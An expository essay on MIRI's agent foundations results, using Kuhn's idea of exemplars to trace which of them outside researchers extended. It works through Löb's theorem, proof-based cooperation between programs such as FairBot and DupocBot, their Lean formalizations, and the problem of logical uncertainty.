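# Why Outside Researchers Extended Some Agent Foundations Results and Not Others

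## What is a Kuhnian exemplar, and what would count as one here?

Agent foundations is the attempt to find mathematical theories of ideal reasoning and action for agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent here is anything, whether a person or a program, that chooses actions to reach goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Existing theories of rational choice describe him fairly well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, so she can alter herself. Her own choice is also a fact about the world, which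 she might work out before she makes it. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy in the way they already understand Alexei.

Both of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Between 2013 and 2016 researchers at or near MIRI produced five well-known theoretical results, here in date order:

- Tiling agents (2013): agents that approve successors of their own kind, so that the design can repeat without end.
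- Löbian cooperation (2014): programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will.
- Reflective oracles (2015): devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of machines that may themselves consult the device.
- Quantilization (2016): picking at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, where an ordinary optimizer would take the single best-looking one.
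- Logical induction (2016): a way to price mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

Researchers outside MIRI built on some of these results and largely passed over others. Citation counts are a poor guide to which ones they built on, because an author can cite a result in an introduction without using it. The exemplar, a concept from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, is a better guide.

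### Paradigm, disciplinary matrix, exemplar

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles guided by a "paradigm". In his 1969 postscript to the second edition, he reported that one sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of the word in the book. Kuhn attributed most of the variation to loose style and kept two of the uses.

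Kuhn's exemplars are the concrete solved problems that a scientific community shares. They are paradigms in the narrow sense. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the community's members share that lets them talk easily and agree in their judgments, which Kuhn renamed the disciplinary matrix. Besides exemplars, the matrix includes formulas that nobody in the group disputes, such as f = ma, favoured models, such as the picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls, and values, such as a preference for accurate numerical predictions. Kuhn thought exemplars were the newest and least understood part of his book.

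The inclined plane is a standard exemplar. A physics student who works out how a block slides down a smooth slope already knows that force equals mass times acceleration. She learns how to find the force. Gravity pulls straight down, the slope pushes back, and only the part of gravity that points along the slope speeds the block up, so the acceleration is g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall and θ is the angle of the slope. When she meets a pendulum a week later, she can see the bob as a body on a slope whose steepness keeps changing. For free fall, f = ma becomes mg = m d²s/dt², with s the distance fallen; for a pendulum of length l, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt², with θ now the angle of the string. Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch" because its form changes in this way from problem to problem. A person can accept it without question and still have no idea what to write down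 for a new case. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. They usually get past this by finding a way to see the new problem as like one they have already solved.

Researchers work the same way, and Kuhn gives an example of what descent from an exemplar looks like. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one incline gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on another, whatever the slope, and he came to see a pendulum with a point-sized bob as the same situation. Christiaan Huygens then studied a real pendulum, whose weight is spread along its length. He imagined it as many of Galileo's point pendulums tied together, cut the ties in mid-swing, and reasoned that their common centre of gravity must still rise to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating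 each particle as if it were one of Huygens's freed bobs. One law covers all three problems, but the bare statement of that law would not have helped anyone who did not know the problems, and each man needed the previous solution as a model.

An exemplar also keeps a research community supplied with work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them and sets the standard for a good solution. In Kuhn's sense, a puzzle is like a crossword in that people expect it to have a solution and expect success to depend mostly on their own skill. His contrasting example was a cure for cancer, which matters far more but may not be a puzzle, because nobody can be sure that a solution exists. An open problem can therefore be deep, famous and clearly stated and still give a newcomer nothing to work on. Several of the problems on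 Demski and Garrabrant's list look like this, such as how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took an action that it can prove it will not take.

Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, stresses that Kuhn compared following a model to following precedent in common law, rather than to a schoolchild mechanically producing *laudo, laudas, laudat* from *amo, amas, amat*. A judge who follows a precedent extends it to facts that the earlier court never saw, and the new ruling adds to the old one without replacing it. Kindi also points out that Kuhn later dropped "disciplinary matrix" and found little use for "exemplar" as his interests moved towards language, but the idea he held in 1969 is the one that matters for the five results.

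### Four steps from mention to exemplar

Kuhn gave no way to measure how close a result is to being an exemplar. The scale below is an attempt to make his idea checkable against the literature.

1. Cited in passing. A later author mentions the result as background or motivation, and the later work would stand unchanged without it.
2. Used. A later author needs the definition or the theorem. Take it away and a proof fails, or an experiment no longer has anything to test.
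3. Modelled on. A later author poses and solves a new puzzle by treating it as like the original. The original theorem may drop out entirely, so long as the way of setting up and attacking the problem survives.
4. Taught. Newcomers to some community work through the result as a standard exercise before they do research of their own.

Steps 3 and 4 together make an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. His definition starts with the exercises that students do and adds the solutions in journals that show working scientists how to do their job. The steps usually come in order, but a lecturer can put a result on a syllabus even if nobody ever extends it.

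Steps 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, and some cases will require judgment. Suppose someone reproves the original theorem under a slightly weaker assumption. The result belongs at step 2 if the old argument works with a few symbols changed, much as a student conjugates a new Latin verb by following a familiar one. It belongs at step 3 if the argument needed a new form, as Huygens's did when he moved from a point pendulum to an extended one.

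Who did the work matters as much as what kind of work it was, since a small team can keep extending its own result for years without anyone else taking an interest. An author counts as inside if they co-wrote the original result or had been on MIRI's staff by the time the later work appeared. An extension is inside when all its authors are, outside when none of them is, and mixed otherwise. Guests at MIRI workshops and holders of MIRI grants count as outside, but the tie is worth mentioning. The rule is strict enough to class a paper by four university professors and one former MIRI researcher as mixed, even if the professors did nearly everything. Wrongly counting an extension as outside seems worse, because the question is whether other people would develop a result without those who made it.

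### Where the frame fits badly

Kuhn wrote about mature sciences, in which the members of a community have had similar educations, read the same technical literature and drawn many of the same lessons from it. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, treats this initiation into a research tradition as a key element of Kuhn's account. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn illustrates it with a small boy at the zoo whose father points at birds and corrects him until he can tell swans from geese without having heard a definition of either. Agent foundations in 2013 had hardly any teachers and no agreed set of examples. People came to it from mathematics, computer science and philosophy, where they had learned other exemplars. It was therefore hard for any result to reach step 4, and a failure to reach it is weak evidence that the result itself was at fault.

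Kuhn's 1969 postscript does leave room for such a field. He had earlier written as if immature sciences lacked paradigms, but in the postscript he says that the competing schools of an immature field share exemplars too. A mature science has a different kind of paradigm, which identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever enough person of success. A small field isn't ruled out either. Kuhn expected a typical scientific community to have about a hundred members, and thought a revolution could take place in a group of fewer than twenty-five.

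The other limit is that a result is an exemplar only for a particular group. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners first, and a subject matter only through them. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both rely on the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, but beyond its elementary applications they learn it through different solved problems. A result in agent foundations could likewise be the model problem for thirty people and a curiosity to everyone else, so we can't say whether it is an exemplar without specifying the group. To find groups of that size, Kuhn suggested looking at who attends the same special conferences, who sends drafts to whom and who cites whom.

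Outsiders can also use a tool without sharing the purpose it was made for. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century used the combining weights from John Dalton's atomic theory while disagreeing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed. Similarly, a game theorist might extend a theorem from MIRI without having any view on the dangers of advanced AI. That still counts as an extension, and it may be the most informative kind for tracing who built on what.

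### Provability and Löb's theorem

Löbian cooperation and tiling agents both rest on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Within MIRI, the theorem had itself reached step 4 by 2015. That year Patrick LaVictoire gave an introductory talk on how often MIRI's papers applied it, and he later turned the talk into a written guide for newcomers, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015). MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes his short explanation that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

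A formal system consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further sentences from them. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. A proof in it is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that one can code every sentence and proof as a number. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, "there is a proof of φ" then becomes a claim about numbers, which Peano arithmetic can express. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □φ and read it as "φ is provable". The sentence □φ differs from φ because it is about whether a proof of φ exists, while φ itself might be about prime numbers.

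The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out three facts that Löb isolated about the provability operator □. If the system proves φ, it also proves □φ. It proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which means that if an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent. It also proves □φ → □□φ, which means that whatever is provable is provably provable.

One might expect a fourth fact, □φ → φ: if φ is provable, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes this for every φ. Löb showed that the system itself can hardly ever prove it:

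If the system proves □φ → φ, then it already proves φ.

The system can also prove a coded version of the theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if the system proves it, and one would expect a sound system to prove that much even about sentences it has not settled. LaVictoire used the example "2 + 2 = 5" when a reader asked about this point. Peano arithmetic refutes that sentence, so "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If Peano arithmetic could prove the latter, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. This is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

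Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. Löb's theorem implies that they all are, because the system proves that such a sentence φ is equivalent to □φ, so it proves □φ → φ, and by the theorem it then proves φ.

The proof is short. Gödel's methods allow one to build a sentence B that is provably equivalent to "if B is provable, then φ", that is, to □B → φ. Assume that the system proves □φ → φ. Then:

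1. From □B the system can derive □(□B → φ), because B and □B → φ are provably equivalent.
2. Since provability respects implication, it can go on to derive □□B → □φ.
3. It can also derive □□B from □B, by the third fact. So it proves □B → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □B → φ.
5. But □B → φ is equivalent to B, so the system has just proved B, and by the first fact it proves □B.
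6. Steps 4 and 5 together yield φ.

Demski and Garrabrant show what this can do to an agent. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks safe, since the ten is better.

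Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose that P is provable. Then the program, given enough time to search, finds a proof and takes the five, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars.

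The sentence P is provable only because a proof of it would cause the program to make it true. In Löbian cooperation, the same loop produces mutual cooperation instead of a bad bargain. For tiling agents, Löb's theorem is a limitation. To rely on everything its own proof system proves, an agent needs □φ → φ for every φ, which it cannot prove if the system is consistent. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

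## How do programs cooperate by proving things about each other, and who extended the result?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 3. Fear of retaliation can keep people cooperating over many rounds, but not when the game is played only once.

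Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program, which reads the other program's source code and then outputs a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but there are better ones, because a player who changes programs may also change the other program's move. Researchers now call the study of such games open-source game theory.

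Two very simple programs serve as test opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they receive.

### CliqueBot and the problem it left

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. It can make this comparison because a program can reproduce its own source code, using a trick called quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

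The idea is much older than MIRI. According to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each presented it again later. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also used such programs to prove "folk theorems", which characterize the payoffs that program equilibria can reach. By then the game had a definition, a notion of equilibrium and a published solution.

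The solution had an obvious flaw, because two CliqueBots that differ by a single space defect against each other. A programmer can give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but then a human has to do all the reasoning in advance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for a program that judges its opponent by what the opponent does, however it is written, and that still can't be exploited. Anyone who knew Tennenholtz's paper could see what they were trying to improve.

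A program that runs its opponent's program and copies its move never finishes against another such program, because each keeps running the other. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had tried looking for fixed points, meaning pairs of moves that fit both programs' conditions. But many pairs of programs have several fixed points or none, so this approach doesn't determine what the programs should play.

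### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. This version of FairBot is an idealization, because no program can finish a search through infinitely many proofs. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

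The outcome is less clear when FairBot meets FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since the two programs could each find a proof that the other cooperates, or neither could find one. Vladimir Slepnev settled the question in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission. They also gave a version for two separately written FairBots, which is easier to follow.

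Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □A means that Peano arithmetic has a proof of A. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is just a description of the code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates with it, and the other way round.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
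3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate can be cut down to a proof about either one.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 says "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate", and Löb's theorem turns that into a proof that both cooperate.

So the proofs that the two FairBots search for exist, and both cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, but it can here because the programs' code makes φ true whenever φ has a proof.

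The same argument does not prove mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. This default matters a great deal, as a later program with the opposite default shows.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with FairBots that use a different proof system. One could search for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, because the proof uses only what the two systems have in common.

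### PrudentBot, and why the matches can be computed

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious weakness and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

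The DefectBot check needs a proof system stronger than Peano arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails, meaning that Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The claim therefore depends on Peano arithmetic being consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. So PrudentBot makes this check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

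FairBot and PrudentBot are "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on which statements are provable about how their opponent plays against them and against simpler programs. One can compute in finite time how two modal agents play each other, although each searches through infinitely many proofs.

The method comes from Saul Kripke's semantics for modal logic. It uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □φ counts as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every claim of provability counts as true there. One works out each program's move at level 0, uses that to find its move at level 1, and continues upward. The moves eventually stop changing, and the settled move is the one the program actually makes.

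| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

At level 0, everything counts as provable, even a contradiction. "There is a proof that DefectBot cooperates" is therefore true at that level, so FairBot cooperates. The claim is false at level 1, because DefectBot defects at level 0, and FairBot defects from then on. PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot. It checks for a proof that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot. At level 0 the "if" part is false, because a contradiction counts as provable, so the whole statement is true by default. The statement first becomes false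 at level 1, so PrudentBot first defects at level 2.

The ladder also shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. Without the "if Peano arithmetic is consistent" clause, PrudentBot would require its opponent to defect against DefectBot at every level, including level 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot.

Two of the 2014 authors wrote a Haskell program that does these calculations fast enough to run tournaments among dozens of agents. A newcomer can invent an agent, see how it fares and ask why. Barasz and colleagues also proved that any agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must check its opponent against some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. They did not find a good definition of the best modal agent, and several natural definitions ran into obstacles. Earlier results by Luca Anderlini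 and David Canning had similarly ruled out optimal play for Turing machines that read each other's code.

### Bounded searches

A real program has to stop, so its search for proofs needs a limit. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem and that, with the right parameters, all the theorems in their paper would hold for programs with a limit on proof length. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, worked this out for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019. Under this report's rule, Critch's work is an inside extension.

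The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p[k] about a number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k above some point, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. If f grows faster than roughly the logarithm of k, there is a threshold above which the system proves p[k] for every k. Any proof about DupocBot(k) must contain the number k, which takes about log k digits, so the budget f(k) must have room for that and the rest of the argument.

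To apply the theorem, let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. This implication is provable from the code, so DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. Critch also showed that DupocBot cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

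In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what the programs would do, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it. Around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect. They typically thought DupocBot would have to prove that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves something, without end. The proof avoids this regress by constructing one sentence that refers to itself.

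### Ten open problems

Critch had left MIRI for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote the 2022 paper with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, so the paper counts as mixed. It introduced several new programs, including CupodBot(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which is DupocBot with the moves swapped. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks nicer than DupocBot because it defects only when it has proved that its opponent will defect, and so never exploits anyone. A proof that both defect would make them defect, so by bounded Löb such a proof exists. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it cooperates both with itself and with DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

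Critch and colleagues also wrote a probabilistic version of DupocBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two of these bots play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is close to 1 when q is close to 1.

Critch and colleagues then listed ten open problems and explained why some of them were hard. One was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they rejected a symmetry argument for this outcome. According to that argument, exactly one of the two must cooperate, and it can't be DupocBot, which never cooperates with a defector. The argument fails because swapping the moves in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so the two programs are not exact mirror images.

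### The Lean formalizations

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. Two groups have formalized proof-based cooperation in Lean. A. M. Berns released the library ModalAgents in 2026, which covers the 2014 paper's modal agents, whose proof searches are unlimited. Berns did not write the 2014 paper and probably counts as an outside researcher, but the library is part of a collection called Formalized Agent Foundations, which suggests an interest in agent foundations as a whole and not only in game theory.

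In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did the same for programs with bounded searches. The six authors are at ETH Zürich, the University of Toronto, Oxford and several other institutions, so this is an outside extension. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and Lean's kernel checked every theorem.

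They also settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, by repairing the symmetry argument. Their proof system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move. An axiom makes one symbol equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to name programs so that the swap turns each program's name into the name of its mirror image.

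DupocBot's search now succeeds exactly when the mirrored search succeeds. Since CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot, the two must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, at every budget k. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result. The theorem does not cover proof systems that treat the two moves differently, and the 2022 paper did not specify its proof system.

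Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had asked what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, marked the question as easy, and answered that both cooperate. In fact DIMCID defects against every program once its budget is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which is true because DIMCID does not cooperate. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by bounded Löb it does. The program that took five dollars instead of ten went wrong in the same way, by proving an "if" sentence and then making its condition false.

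Four of the ten problems now have a full or partial answer:

| | Problem from 2022 | Theorem from Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does Löb's theorem have a simpler proof that refers directly to itself? | None |
| 2 | When will a population that includes DupocBots come to reward easily verified cooperation? | None |
| 3 | What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot? | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
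| 4 | Can two DupocBots with a cleverer search finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer? | None |
| 5 | What happens when CupodBot meets CIMCIC? | It depends on an open question about proof lengths |
| 6 | What happens when DupocBot meets DIMCID? | Both defect |
| 7 | Is there a bounded provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths? | None |
| 8 | Can the 2014 Haskell program report the proof lengths that agents need? | None |
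| 9 | Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | Yes, but whether it cooperates with itself depends on an open question about proof lengths |
| 10 | Can a program handle a third move that is worse for the opponent than defection? | None |

The answers to problems 5 and 9 depend on how hard it is to prove that a search failed. A program can search all proofs of up to k characters and find nothing, but proving that there was nothing to find may take more than k characters. For any particular n, the system can prove "no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction", but it is an open question whether it can do so in about n characters. If it can't, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other.

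So the 2014 claim that everything would carry over to bounded programs was too hasty, at least for this form of PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues gave all their programs the same proof system, whereas the original PrudentBot makes its DefectBot check in a stronger one. A bounded version that did the same would seemingly avoid the difficulty, but they did not analyse one.

### How large must the budget be, and did Critch's argument need repair?

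All these theorems say that programs cooperate "for large k". None of them says how large. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, made the question into an open problem, MAIS-01. Write S ⊢≤ₖ P if the proof system S has a proof of P with at most k symbols, and |P| for the length of the sentence P. The problem is to find the smallest function F for which

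S ⊢≤ₖ (□P → P) implies S ⊢≤F(k, |P|) P.

If the hypothesis of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of its conclusion be? Much of the added length probably comes from the step in Löb's argument where the system, having proved the self-referring sentence B, must prove that it has proved it. This requires writing out, inside the system, a check of the whole proof of B. Levine wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants, which a programmer could use to set the limit on proof length. As a smaller first step, he suggests choosing a weak proof system and two specific agents and tabulating the lowest k at which they cooperate.

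MAIS-01 also includes a version about the game itself. For a specific proof system, it asks for "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem", and then for an explicit threshold from "the repaired cooperation argument". Internal domination most likely means that the system itself must be able to prove that the budget grows faster than the proofs it has to hold. The word "repaired" suggests that an earlier version of the argument had a flaw.

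Patrick Stevens raised an early objection in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016). He accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but worried that the threshold might not be an ordinary whole number. Peano arithmetic's axioms also hold for structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and no axioms of the same kind can exclude them. If the threshold were one of these elements, no budget that anyone could give a program would reach it. Critch posted a revised version a month later, though it is unclear whether Stevens prompted the changes. The objection does not seem to apply to the 2022 statement of the theorem, in which the threshold is explicitly an ordinary number. It also does not matter which structure a program is "working in", because a program looks for finite proofs, and whatever follows from the axioms is true of the ordinary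 numbers.

The 2022 statement has a different problem, which is that it requires only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of log k, however small. That looks too weak, because even writing a sentence that mentions k takes a certain multiple of log k characters. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof would fit within the limit, so the hypothesis would hold trivially for almost any statement and the theorem would prove far too much. The condition should presumably require a large enough multiple, determined by the proof system. This doesn't affect DupocBot, whose f(k) = k is far larger.

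Critch also assumed that the system can check one of its own proofs in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their own system. This bound is much worse than a proportional one, but it is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are tiny compared with k. Proving the bound alone took about 96,000 lines of Lean.

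Critch's argument needed tightening, but its conclusion about DupocBot stands, and a computer has checked it for one specific system. The new proof also seems to supply the internal domination for that system. It still doesn't give the general function F or a number for the threshold.

### Simulation instead of proof

Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) avoids the endless regress without using formal logic. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes about twenty runs on average if ε is 5%. Each earlier run then copies that result, so both programs cooperate.

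A player who submits DefectBot against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 2/3, so two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium. They can still be exploited, because each cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

Oesterheld's 2019 paper is an unusual outside extension because it kept the 2014 paper's goal and the name FairBot but dropped its proof-based method. His 2022 note does depend on that method. It shows that ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, cooperates with the proof-based programs. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will, and the simulator copies whatever DupocBot does. So if it is provable that the simulator cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. The simulator also cooperates with CIMCIC.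 PrudentBot needs a slight change to tolerate an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. After that change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

None of the four can reproduce Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this limit in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). They generalized the simulating program and characterized the equilibria such programs can reach, which depend on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. Their paper is also outside work, but it extends Oesterheld's program rather than the Löbian one, and cites the 2014 paper as an earlier approach to the same problem. Some of its funding came from organisations concerned with risks from AI, including the Cooperative AI Foundation.

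The case for simulation is that it is simpler and takes less computation than proof search. Running a program is an everyday operation, whereas a blind search through all proofs of up to k characters takes time exponential in k. Levine reports that supporters of simulation also consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the Löbian approach. Critch and colleagues replied that the theorem holds whatever order a program tries proofs in. If two DupocBots first try the proof of their own mutual cooperation, both finish in a fraction of a second. A program could also use the search heuristics of existing proof software and give priority to proofs that immediately close a loop of mutual reasoning.

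This reply shows that proof search need not be slow, but only when the programmer already knows which proof to try. If the opponent's code is unfamiliar, the proof has to fit its details, and Critch and colleagues accept that a more flexible program will be slower. Their fourth open problem was to build such a program and see whether it finishes on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues did not attempt it. Running the searches was impractical, so they proved what the programs would do in each match.

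## How does a market of traders price unproved mathematics, and who extended the result?

FairBot and its relatives act only on proofs. The obvious alternative for a reasoner that has to act before it finds a proof is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices in a market that efficiently computable traders try to exploit. All five authors, including Critch, worked at MIRI.

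### Why ordinary probability theory does not cover mathematics

A person who knows exactly which program a computer runs can be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, and thinking won't tell her how it landed. Or she may know the input but not have done the computation. For example, if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, she could find out by calculating the digit.

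Probability theory allows doubt about a coin toss but not about a digit of π. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. In logic, a true sentence follows from any sentence, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, her probability for φ must be zero by the same reasoning. Someone who follows probability theory perfectly must therefore already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience.

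Garrabrant and colleagues, writing in 2016, trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out the conditions for coherent probabilities on sentences of formal logic. Every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Nobody can meet these conditions in practice, because that requires knowing every theorem. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested a more modest rule, that a reasoner has to respect an implication only once she has proved it. People can follow this rule, but it gives no guidance on implications that a mathematician suspects but has not proved.

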